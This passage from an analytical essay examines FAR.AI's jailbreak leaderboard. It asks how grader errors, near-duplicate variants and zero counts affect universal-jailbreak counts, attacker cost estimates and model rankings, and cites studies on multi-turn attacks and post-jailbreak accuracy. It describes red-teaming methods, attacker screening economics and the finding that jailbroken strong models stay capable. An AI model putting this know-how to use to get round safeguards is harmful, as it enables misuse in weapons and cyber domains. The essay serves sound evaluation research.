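A high count can overstate the variety of successful attacks. Each of the 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 combines techniques from a catalog of 67, and many share most of their techniques, although *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes them as "distinct". The overlap is especially common in the expert pool, because the red-teamer consistently included the techniques with a good track record. Some of the 385 expert jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 may be small variations on the same idea.

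A raw count depends on how many near-duplicates the testers put in the pool. If FAR.AI had added 100 minor variations of a jailbreak that works, the count could have risen by 100 without revealing any new weakness. A grading error can also remove a whole family of variants from the count if they all produce a style of answer that the grader misjudges.

Large families of similar jailbreaks make it easier to detect that something works. Suppose that ten similar variants each work 90% of the time and the grader's errors are independent. Each variant has a 17% chance of being counted as universal, but the chance that at least one is counted is 84% (calculated). With the biology error rates, the chance that at least one is counted is only about 6%.

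Timm and colleagues adjust for duplicates in one of their cost estimates. They start by measuring the overlap between two variants as the number of techniques the variants share, divided by the number that appear in either. Techniques common to the whole pool don't count. A variant made of techniques A, B and C and another made of A, B and D share two out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. If $n$ equally successful variants have an average overlap of $\rho$, the formula reduces to an effective number of

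$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

distinct jailbreaks. The denominator is the design effect again, with variants in place of animals. Ten variants with an average overlap of 0.5 count as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks. With an overlap of 0.3 (an invented figure), 63 variants would count as 3.2 and 385 as 3.3, so the sixfold difference between Grok 4.5's random and expert counts would almost vanish.

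### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of cost, and its headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages. Each is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by that number gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini (calculated). The averages are not adjusted for duplicates. If the test missed half of the universal jailbreaks, the average cost would be twice as high as it should be.

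The more elaborate figure estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The attacker tries variants in random order and tests each on 8 requests. Any variant that works on at least half of these goes on to a full test of 103 requests, which is the number needed to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is the product of four quantities:

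1. the price of one attempt;
2. the average number of attempts per variant, which is 8 plus another 95 for each variant that passes the first screen;
3. the number of variants the attacker has to try, which is the size of the pool divided by the number that would pass both tests;
4. the discount for duplicates, which is the number of successful variants divided by the effective number of distinct ones.

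Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, and 20 of 1,000 variants would pass both tests, but these 20 amount to only about 7 distinct jailbreaks. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average and tries 50 variants to find one that passes both tests, which costs about $44. Discounting the 20 to 7 multiplies this by almost three, to about $125 per distinct jailbreak.

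An attacker who gives every variant the full test pays about 5 to 11 times as much as one who screens first (calculated from the published estimates).

The discount for duplicates is harder to justify as a measure of an attacker's effort, because an attacker who tries variants in random order finds the first working one equally soon whether or not the working ones resemble each other. The discount makes more sense as a measure of how exposed a model is, since a developer could probably fix a family of similar jailbreaks with one patch. However, the discount compares only the variants' ingredients, and two variants with different ingredients might exploit the same weakness.

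The two kinds of cost can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24. But in the more elaborate estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had universal jailbreaks, at $206, and chemical is the cheapest, at $102. One possible reason is that there was more duplication among the cyber jailbreaks.

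Missed successes also raise the elaborate cost estimate. FAR.AI converts each measured success rate into a reliability score before estimating the chance of passing the full test. It treats a measured 90% as fully reliable and scores 50% or below as zero. If a variant works 90% of the time but its measured rate is 69%, this method treats it as working 63% of the time and gives it less than a 1% chance of passing (calculated). The variant therefore hardly lowers the estimated cost, although a real attacker could use it.

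### What a count of zero rules out

When a test finds no universal jailbreaks, neither formula gives a finite cost, because both divide by the number found. FAR.AI instead reports a lower bound of $14,200, based on a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three.

Suppose that a share $q$ of all possible variants are universal. The chance that a random sample of $n$ variants contains none of them is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with a zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

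$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants, the limit is 0.3%. The catalog allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. So even with a perfect grader, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 variants would be compatible with there being 300,000 in the catalog.

The rule doesn't apply in the same way to the 500 expert variants, because they aren't a random sample. The rule also covers only the techniques in the catalog. Each variant uses one of 23 core strategies, so anyone generalizing to other strategies would have a sample of 23 at best. Even if FAR.AI had picked those strategies at random, which it didn't, the limit would be about 12%.

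To convert the limit into a cost, FAR.AI uses 3 as the number of working variants in its cost formula. An attacker would then expect to try at least a third of the pool before finding a universal jailbreak. If the pool is the 1,000 random variants, $14,200 works out to about $43 per variant tried (calculated).

The $14,200 bound is rough. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every model and domain with a zero, although API prices differ between models. They also give the same figure whether or not the attacker screens variants first. By their formula, an attacker who screened variants on a very well-defended model would make little more than 8 attempts per variant instead of 103. If the $14,200 assumes 103 attempts per variant, the bound for the attacker who screens should be closer to $1,100 (calculated). The figure is best read as a common ceiling for the method rather than a cost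 specific to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How missed jailbreaks weaken the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test would have recognized any universal jailbreak in the sample. If it recognizes one only with probability $s$, the share of variants that are both universal and counted is $qs$, so a zero limits $qs$ instead of $q$:

$$q\lesssim\frac{3}{ns}$$

The number of variants an attacker expects to try is $1/q$, which is now at least $ns/3$ instead of $n/3$. The lower bound on the cost is therefore multiplied by $s$. The next table applies this to FAR.AI's 1,000 random variants and its $14,200 bound (calculated with independent errors, ignoring the small losses in the early screens):

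| Error rates and true success rate | Detection probability $s$ | Largest share of universal variants | Lower bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 0.3% | $14,200 |
| Cyber, 90% | 87% | 0.3% | $12,400 |
| Overall, 100% | 67% | 0.4% | $9,500 |
| Overall, 90% | 17% | 1.8% | $2,400 |
| Biology, 100% | 8% | about 4% | $1,200 |
| Biology, 90% | 0.6% | about half | under $100 |

The last row is unrealistic for any model, because people reading the responses would have noticed if half of all random variants worked 90% of the time in biology. But it shows that, with those error rates, a count of zero would be nearly worthless on its own as evidence about biology. Other results, such as the average success rate and the scores of variants that narrowly failed, would be much more informative.

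The reduction applies to an attacker who can recognize a working jailbreak, for example by reading the answers. An attacker who relied on FAR.AI's grader would miss the same variants FAR.AI did, so the original bound would still apply. Real attackers have a strong reason to read the model's answers, although many would lack the knowledge to judge them.

Nobody knows which row applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the grader's false negative rate on these models hasn't been measured. Both models stayed at the ceiling when FAR.AI varied the pass mark between 60% and 90%. This is reassuring, because a 60% mark would catch most variants that truly work 90% of the time if the overall error rates hold. But FAR.AI reports only the median over the five domains for this check, so a universal jailbreak in one or two domains could have gone unnoticed.

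### What other searches have found

In other tests too, a count of zero universal jailbreaks has held only for the attacks used. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026, red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for an Anthropic defense in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They did find jailbreaks that weren't universal. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a more powerful automated method that works on closed models and, unlike FAR.AI's attacks, is adaptive.

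Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using four families of jailbreak technique and 7,826 harmful requests, and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success, which guards against false positives but can't recover successes that the initial grading missed. The successes didn't have to come from universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's counts of zero universal jailbreaks.

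Gleave also doesn't take the zeros as proof that a model has no universal jailbreaks. He told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI can still find them in the strongest models, though it takes its experts weeks. Davies reported a 100% success rate across the systems his team had tested. Given that record, a new model with a count of zero most likely has universal jailbreaks that weren't in the pool.

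### Lessons from disease surveys

Veterinary epidemiologists have long had a way to interpret surveys that find no positives with an imperfect test, because countries that want to trade livestock have to show that their herds are free of certain diseases. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that proving this with certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Epidemiologists instead choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection they want to be able to detect, and calculate the chance that a survey would find at least one positive if the disease were present at that level.

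For a confidence level $C$, a design prevalence $P$ and a test sensitivity $Se$, the number of herds needed is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-P\cdot Se)}$$

*Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, on a viral disease of cattle, gives a sample size of 106 herds for a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 3.5% of herds are infected and the test's sensitivity is 80%. A perfect test would need only 85 herds (calculated). The sensitivity was uncertain. A preliminary field study in Bulgaria had put it at 59%, which would have required 144 herds (calculated), but the report based its figure on later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia, which found 75% to 80%.

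In a jailbreak test, the variants correspond to the herds and the variant-level detection probability to the sensitivity. To rule out a share of 0.3% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 1,000 random variants with a perfect grader, 6,000 if the detection probability is 17%, and 12,000 if it is 8% (calculated). Improving the grader would take far fewer resources than running that many variants.

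Designers of disease surveys usually assume that false positives don't matter, because officials investigate every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. Meletis and colleagues warn that this assumption fails without confirmatory tests. Jailbreak testers can likewise investigate every variant they count. They can also regrade the stored responses of the variants that failed, which is easier than retesting animals.

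Some surveys accept a negative result only if the sample is large enough. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology*, a study of Johne's disease in Minnesota dairy herds, used a milk test that catches only 52% of infected cows. It calculated how many cows had to be tested in each herd to show that the herd was free of the disease. It excluded herds with no positives and too few tests instead of classifying them as negative.

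A leaderboard could mark such results as undetermined. FAR.AI's cost table instead rates every cell above $5,000 as "Strong", including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given the biology error rates and a jailbreak that always works, the bound for those two cells would be about $1,200, in FAR.AI's "Moderate" band.

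## Testing whether the ranking of models survives

FAR.AI claims that its grader's errors don't affect the comparison between models. That depends on the grader missing about the same share of successes on each model. Even then, the argument works better for average success rates than for counts of universal jailbreaks.

### What equal error rates guarantee

Suppose a grader has the same sensitivity $S$ and false positive rate $F$ on models A and B, whose true success rates are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Each expected measured rate is $F+(S-F)\,\theta$. Subtracting one from the other removes the first $F$ and leaves

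$$r_A-r_B=(S-F)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

If $S$ is greater than $F$, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher expected measured rate. The expected measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by $S-F$. With FAR.AI's overall error rates, this factor is 0.74, so a true gap of 20 percentage points becomes a measured gap of about 15. A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so the testers need roughly 1.8 times as many attempts ($1/0.74^2$) to detect it.

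The ratio of two models' measured rates equals the ratio of their true rates, $r_A/r_B=\theta_A/\theta_B$, only if there are no false positives. False positives pull the measured ratio toward 1. With FAR.AI's error rates, true rates of 10% and 1% become measured rates of 9.7% and 3.0%, so a tenfold difference looks like a threefold one (calculated).

The proof doesn't extend to counts of universal jailbreaks. Suppose that 100 variants each work on 80% of the goals on model A, while 20 variants work on every goal on model B. A then has five times as many universal jailbreaks. But with FAR.AI's overall error rates on both models and independent errors, the test should detect only 1.2% of the variants that work on 80% of the goals and 67% of those that work on every goal, so it should count about 1 on A and 13 on B. If all the remaining variants in a pool of 1,000 fail, the measured average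 success rates are still in the right order, at about 8% for A and 4% for B.

Research on search engines gives some reason to think that a ranking can survive noisy labels. In the late 1990s, Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared rankings of search systems that used different people's judgments of which documents were relevant. The people often disagreed, but the systems came out in nearly the same order. However, a wrong label on a document affects every search system that retrieves it, while a wrong verdict on a jailbreak response changes only the score of the model that produced it.

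In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues (2024) study a closer case. They have language models judge the outputs of many AI systems, then test how well the resulting ranking matches one based on human preferences. They also measure each judge's bias toward particular systems, since a judge that does well overall can still misrank one system.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

Differential error is grading error whose rate differs between the models being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it can create a large gap between two equally vulnerable systems, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. The error rates in this table are calculated from the accuracy and measured rates that they give:

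| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Successes missed | 24% | 10% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader makes more false negatives than false positives on system A, and the reverse on system B. System B's measured attack success rate would still be 46%, the same as A's, if only 27% of attacks on it truly succeeded (calculated). A tester who checked only whether the grader was equally accurate on both systems would miss this problem.

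Rankings have flipped this way in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two graders scored the same attack on two Claude models. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%. If each grader had made errors at the same rate on both models, the two graders should have ranked the models in the same order, apart from chance. At least one grader probably had quite different error rates on the two models.

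They also describe a case where the grader made the models appear tied. One attack had a success rate of 0% on every model tested when scored by phrase matching, but rates as high as 43% on GPT models when scored by another grader.

### Why a grader may treat models differently

Models write differently, and style alone can be enough to change their order. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the same responses got different verdicts after a language model had rewritten them as stories. Their error rates imply the following results for two equally vulnerable models, one that answers plainly and one that tells stories (calculated for a true success rate of 50%):

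| Grader | Plain answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 39% |
| LLaMA Guard | 54% | 58% |

The HarmBench classifier makes the storytelling model look much safer, while LLaMA Guard makes it look slightly less safe, a difference of only four responses out of 100.

Response length may also affect the ranking. HarmBench's developers found that measured success rates fall as the target model writes more tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect a grading error, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless. In FAR.AI's test, the output limit was 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two top-ranked models used their higher limits to write longer answers, and if FAR.AI's grader misses more in long answers, both would look safer than they are. FAR.AI could easily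 check this by comparing response lengths across models.

Models also differ in how they refuse. Some refuse outright, while others give a harmless version of what the user wanted, which is harder to grade. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Claude 2.1 had a characteristic safe response that both a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader often counted as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

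In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running their own safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI's comparison had the same problem. OpenAI (2025) used an automated grader and 60 prohibited questions, each with roughly 20 jailbreak variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of this gap. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on the two Claude models, typically when they declined in a nuanced way.

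In one published example, a landlord wants to turn away some tenants without saying why. Sonnet 4 refused and mentioned fair housing law, and the grader marked its response as successful resistance. Opus 4 did not refuse but listed lawful criteria for screening tenants, and the grader marked its response as a failure.

These errors were false positives, so they made the Claude models look worse than they were, whereas FAR.AI's grader mostly makes false negatives. The small gap mostly disappeared on inspection, but the much larger one between these four models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained "extremely clear". OpenAI's correction is more credible because it favored a competitor.

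A grader may also judge its own developer's models differently. FAR.AI's grader, GPT-5.4-mini, comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.6 Sol. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that language-model judges tend to prefer their own outputs. This could bias a jailbreak grader in either direction. It might rate a familiar kind of answer as more helpful and so count more successes, or it might classify as safe the same content the target does and so count fewer. Regrading a sample with a model from another company would show whether the ranking changes.

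### How similar are FAR.AI's error rates?

Timm and colleagues report final false negative rates for only two models, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. Both were easy to jailbreak, and only Gemini is among the four models that FAR.AI ranks.

The rates for the two models with data differ by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +13 points (calculated). The published rates therefore don't establish whether the models' true rates differ or are equal. To narrow the interval to five points either way, FAR.AI would need about 560 labeled successes from each model, compared with the 85 and 161 it has.

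A better question is how different the error rates would have to be to reverse a given ranking. If false positives are negligible, a model's true success rate is its measured rate divided by the grader's sensitivity on it. A model measured at 40% is therefore truly more vulnerable than one measured at 10% unless the grader's sensitivity on the second is less than a quarter of its sensitivity on the first. In general, the order of two models reverses only if

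$$\frac{S_B}{S_A}<\frac{r_B}{r_A}$$

where B is the model with the lower measured rate. The same rule works for counts, with the variant-level detection probability in place of sensitivity.

### Could a top-ranked model be worse than Gemini?

In the random search, FAR.AI counted 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a zero is compatible with an expected count of up to 3. For one of the top-ranked models to have truly had more universal jailbreaks than Gemini, its detection probability would have to be less than

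$$\frac{3}{18}=\frac{1}{6}$$

of Gemini's. For it to have been worse than Grok 4.5, with 63, the figure is 1/21. Chance affects Gemini's count too. At the lower end of its 95% interval, about 11 jailbreaks, the break-even is closer to a quarter.

Because of the 75% pass mark, a modest difference in the false negative rate can produce a sixfold difference in detection. If errors are independent and occur at the final rates for Gemini, a variant that works on every goal has a 59% chance of being counted on that model. That chance falls to a sixth as much, about 10%, when the false negative rate reaches 33% (calculated). For variants that work 90% of the time, a rate of 30% is enough to cause a sixfold drop. These rates are only five to eight percentage points above Gemini's, and the grader already misses a third of successes in biology.

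A reversal is harder with the expert-composed variants, because Gemini had 231 universal jailbreaks among them and the two top-ranked models again had none. If the same rule of thumb applies, the break-even moves to about 1/77. Near-duplicates weaken this evidence, since the grader might miss a whole family of similar variants at once. For variants that always work, a false negative rate of about 39% would still be enough for a reversal, given the steep pass mark (calculated).

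If the grader instead misses whole variants and judges all the others correctly, it would have to make much larger errors to reverse the ranking. It would have to miss about 87% of the universal variants on the top-ranked model for the detection probability there to fall to one sixth of Gemini's, and about 99% for it to fall to 1/77 (calculated).

| How the grader's misses occur | False negative rate needed, random pool | False negative rate needed, expert pool |
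|---|---|---|
| Independently on each response | 33% | 39% |
| On whole variants at a time | 87% | 99% |

(Both rows assume variants that work on every goal.)

The error tables therefore can't rule out a reversal, but other evidence, including FAR.AI's human labels, makes one unlikely. Of the 104 Gemini responses that the grader had marked as failed jailbreaks, 21 were real jailbreaks. At the same rate, the 198 such responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would have included about 40, but the reviewers confirmed none. It is therefore very unlikely that the grader missed real jailbreaks as often in those two models' responses as in Gemini's.

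The labels are much weaker evidence about a rare universal jailbreak. If one variant in 1,000 always worked, but in only one of the five domains, a random sample of 100 attempts would miss it 98% of the time (calculated assuming the sample covers variants and domains evenly). Even with 18 such variants in 1,000, the sample would miss all of them 70% of the time if nothing else worked on the model. But a model with 18 universal jailbreaks would probably also have many variants that work on some of the goals, and those would be easier to find.

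The GPT-5.5 labels are also less reassuring than the Opus ones because reviewers reclassified five supposed misses. If the first labels were right, the grader's sensitivity on GPT-5.5 was probably no higher than 43%. At that sensitivity, almost no variant could get 54 graded successes out of 72, and a count of zero would be uninformative. It would be worth having a third group read those five responses.

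The models stayed in the same order for pass marks from 60% to 90%, which is better evidence, at least where weaknesses span most of the five domains. A variant that always works would still reach the 60% mark about 89% of the time if the grader missed 33% of successes, and about half the time if it missed 39% (calculated). But FAR.AI changed the mark for all models at once, which doesn't correct for a grader that is worse on one model than on another.

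Some of the evidence doesn't involve the grader. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked 100% of the requests to Claude Fable 5 in every domain, before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's systems blocked 81% to 100% of the biology requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and 81% to 94% of the cyber requests, but at most 3% in chemistry, 11% in explosives and 20% in the radiological and nuclear domain. Jailbreaks may get past these filters, but in the three domains where OpenAI blocks little, the rates give more support to Claude Fable 5's position in the ranking than to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

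The combined evidence makes it likely that the two top-ranked models really are better defended against these attacks than the other two, but it doesn't show which of the top two is better defended.

The gap looks more secure in dollars than in counts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents its ranking as based on cost. Dividing the $14,200 bound by Gemini's average of $278 gives a factor of 51, while the counts from the same random search give a factor of 6. The two dollar figures come from different formulas, so the counts are a better basis for testing whether grading errors could reverse the ranking.

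### Grok and Gemini

Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random search (63 against 18) and 1.7 times as many in the expert pool (385 against 231). The next table uses the random-search counts to estimate the number of truly universal variants under three versions of the grader's error rates. The estimates assume that the rates measured on Grok 4.3 also apply to Grok 4.5, that errors are independent, and that each universal variant always works in one domain. They do not account for losses in the early screens.

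| Source of the error rates | Chance of being counted, Grok | Chance of being counted, Gemini | Implied number, Grok | Implied number, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels | 60% | 14% | 105 | 126 |
| Final labels | 71% | 59% | 88 | 31 |
| Final labels, reweighted as if the grader had flagged half of all attempts on each model | 41% | 96% | 152 | 19 |

Grok is clearly more vulnerable than Gemini under the final labels, and the reweighting widens the gap. With the first-round labels, Gemini is slightly more vulnerable. The first two rows differ only because the reviewers took a second look at 84 responses.

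The expert pool makes the first row hard to believe. FAR.AI counted 231 of the 500 expert variants on Gemini. If each had only a 14% chance of being counted in a domain, reaching 231 would require essentially all 500 to work on every request in all four domains outside biology (calculated). So Grok probably has more universal jailbreaks than Gemini, though the true ratio could be very different from the published one.

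Average success rates depend much less on these choices. Under the first-round labels, the grader's sensitivity is 75% on Grok and 68% on Gemini. If we ignore false positives, Grok's measured average would have to be only about a tenth higher than Gemini's for the order to be right. Its measured count would have to be more than four times as high, because the pass mark turns the seven-point difference in sensitivity into a fourfold difference in detection. Timm and colleagues plot the average success rates in a chart, but this check requires them as numbers with intervals.

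Two other results support the published order, but both depend on the same grader. In FAR.AI's cost estimates, Gemini is 2.3 to 3.6 times as expensive to jailbreak as Grok at every published setting for the attacker's first screen (calculated from the medians). The random and expert pools also produce similar rankings of which combinations of model and domain are weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93. If the grader misses a larger share of the successful jailbreaks on Gemini, it will do so in both pools and at every setting, so consistent results across them can't reveal the error.

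### A different attack can give a different order

Even perfect grading would yield a ranking only for the attacks in the test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, compared 15 closed models under two kinds of attack. In the single-turn test, each attack was one prompt. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Some of their results were:

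| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

(The single-turn rate for Nova 2 Lite is calculated from the published difference.)

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looks almost twice as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Pro when the attacker gets one prompt, but Gemini looks nine times as vulnerable as Nova 2 Lite when the attacker can adapt over several turns. Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. Conley and Chang used their dataset's success labels without rechecking them and report no error rates for them, so labeling errors that differ between models may contribute to these gaps. They also used different prompts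 in the two tests. But for missed successes alone to explain the ninefold gap, the share of successful attacks that were labeled as successes would have to be less than a ninth as large for Nova 2 Lite as for Gemini.

The Cisco results partly support FAR.AI's ranking, although they cover older models and many subjects besides weapons and hacking. The Claude and GPT models in the table have much lower rates than Gemini and Grok under both single-prompt and adaptive attacks. This agreement is valuable because the labels come from a different organization's pipeline. The order of Gemini and Grok is less stable. With reasoning turned on, as in FAR.AI's test, Grok is more vulnerable than Gemini to single prompts but less vulnerable to adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's attacks don't adapt, so they are more like the single prompts.

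The number of tries can matter as much as the kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers highly varied. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 31% for the same requests with a single try, although it used a different grader.

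Repeated tries can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, model A might give a harmful answer 2% of the time to every request, while model B always gives one to a tenth of the requests and never to the rest. With one try per request, B has the higher success rate, at 10% against 2%. With 50 tries, A's rate rises to 64% and B's stays at 10%. Both rankings are correct, because the first rate measures how often a single try succeeds and the second measures how often at least one of 50 does. A leaderboard needs to specify how many tries its attacker gets and use the same number for every model.

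### A checklist for rankings

Before publishing a ranking of models by jailbreak resistance, testers can take these steps:

1. Label flagged and unflagged responses from every ranked model, and publish the grader's error rates for each model and each kind of jailbreak, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.
2. For a model that resists nearly everything, obtain some true successes from expert or adaptive attacks, and check how many of them the grader recognizes.
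3. Calculate how much worse the grader would have to be on one model to reverse each pair of ranks. Compare that with the upper end of the interval for its false negative rate, and treat the rate as unknown if there are no labeled successes.
4. Publish average success rates alongside counts, and check whether both give the same order.
5. Have people read all the responses from the highest-scoring variants that still failed, starting with the models at the top of the ranking.
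6. Regrade a sample from every model with a grader from a different developer.
7. Report a tie when the order depends on the choice of labels, grader or pass mark.

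## Deciding what a non-zero count requires

A few percentage points of grading error can change a ranking of models, but judging a single model may require less precision. Timm and colleagues argue that "any non-zero number of universal jailbreaks" in a domain of severe misuse suggests a need for better mitigations, however many others the grader missed. That conclusion follows only if the jailbreak is real, one is enough for an attacker, its answers are useful, finding it takes few resources, and other developers already have defenses that stop it.

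### False positives are an unlikely explanation

Missed successes can't raise a count from zero to one. False positives could, but random grading errors are very unlikely to produce 54 successes out of 72. At FAR.AI's overall false positive rate of 2.3%, a variant that never works would typically get one or two. If errors are independent, its chance of getting 54 is about 1 in $10^{72}$.

Clustered errors are a more serious worry. A variant might get the model to write detailed but harmless text, and the grader might flag all of it. The grader's highest false positive rate on any model was 4.6%, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all those errors came from variants whose responses the grader always flags, the random pool would contain about 46 such variants and the expert pool about 23 (calculated). FAR.AI counted 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini in the random pool and 231 in the expert pool. The error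 rate alone therefore can't rule out that all 18 are false, but it is too low to explain the 231. People also confirmed 64 of the 68 flagged Gemini responses in the labeled sample.

Reading the responses would show whether the count is really above zero. A single confirmed variant is enough, and checking one means reading 72 responses. If readers accept only 50 of them, the variant works on 69% of the goals and no longer meets the definition of universal, but the developer would still have good reason to be concerned.

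### What an attacker can do with one

Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak. Suppose a project requires answers to 20 harmful requests, and each try at a request independently has a 75% chance of working. With one try per request, the attacker gets about 15 answers on average and has a 0.3% chance of getting all 20. With three tries per request, that chance rises to 73%.

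The attempts may not be independent. If the model always refuses the same five requests, repeating them won't help the attacker, and those five might be the hardest steps of the project. But the attacker still has the other 15 answers, and can try those five requests on another model or look for a second jailbreak.

A narrower jailbreak can also be dangerous. Universality is a convenient threshold for testers, but an attacker with one specific question only needs a jailbreak that works on that question. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests.

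The number of jailbreaks matters more for choosing a fix, since hundreds of attacks built from many techniques probably require changing the defenses as a whole instead of adding a single patch.

### How good jailbroken answers are

Neither FAR.AI's grader nor its labelers checked whether the answers were correct, so a jailbreak could be counted as successful even if it gave the attacker a procedure that fails.

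Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. They needed questions with known answers, so they made models refuse harmless questions in biology and math, then broke those refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak. They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

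where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and an attack's success rate didn't predict it. Two attacks could get past the refusals equally often and leave the model with very different abilities. Larger models paid about as much as smaller ones. But these were Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old.

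Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion with newer models. The team, all from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. A model that normally gets 80% of the questions right would drop to 54% with Haiku's loss and 74% with Opus's (calculated). Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack.

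A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also did better on every question set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

The two studies differ in more than the age of the models. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and stronger models are better at deciphering it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

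Their results still include sizable losses, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the questions that need the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model works through many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Such losses could matter most for cyberattacks, which often take many steps. However, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute's universal cyber jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks and seemed to preserve the model's performance.

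The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, similarly says that answers obtained with the institute's own universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. One reason to care about accuracy is the report's finding that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

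None of this research covers FAR.AI's variants on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those variants combine several techniques, and Zhu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy tends to fall as a jailbreak adds more text to the prompt. FAR.AI could measure any loss of accuracy by applying its universal jailbreaks to harmless science questions with known answers. For now, it is reasonable to assume that strong models give useful answers to factual questions when jailbroken, but it is less certain that they do as well on long tasks.

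### The price of finding one

FAR.AI's average costs of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro would deter almost nobody, and the true costs are even lower because grading misses some jailbreaks.

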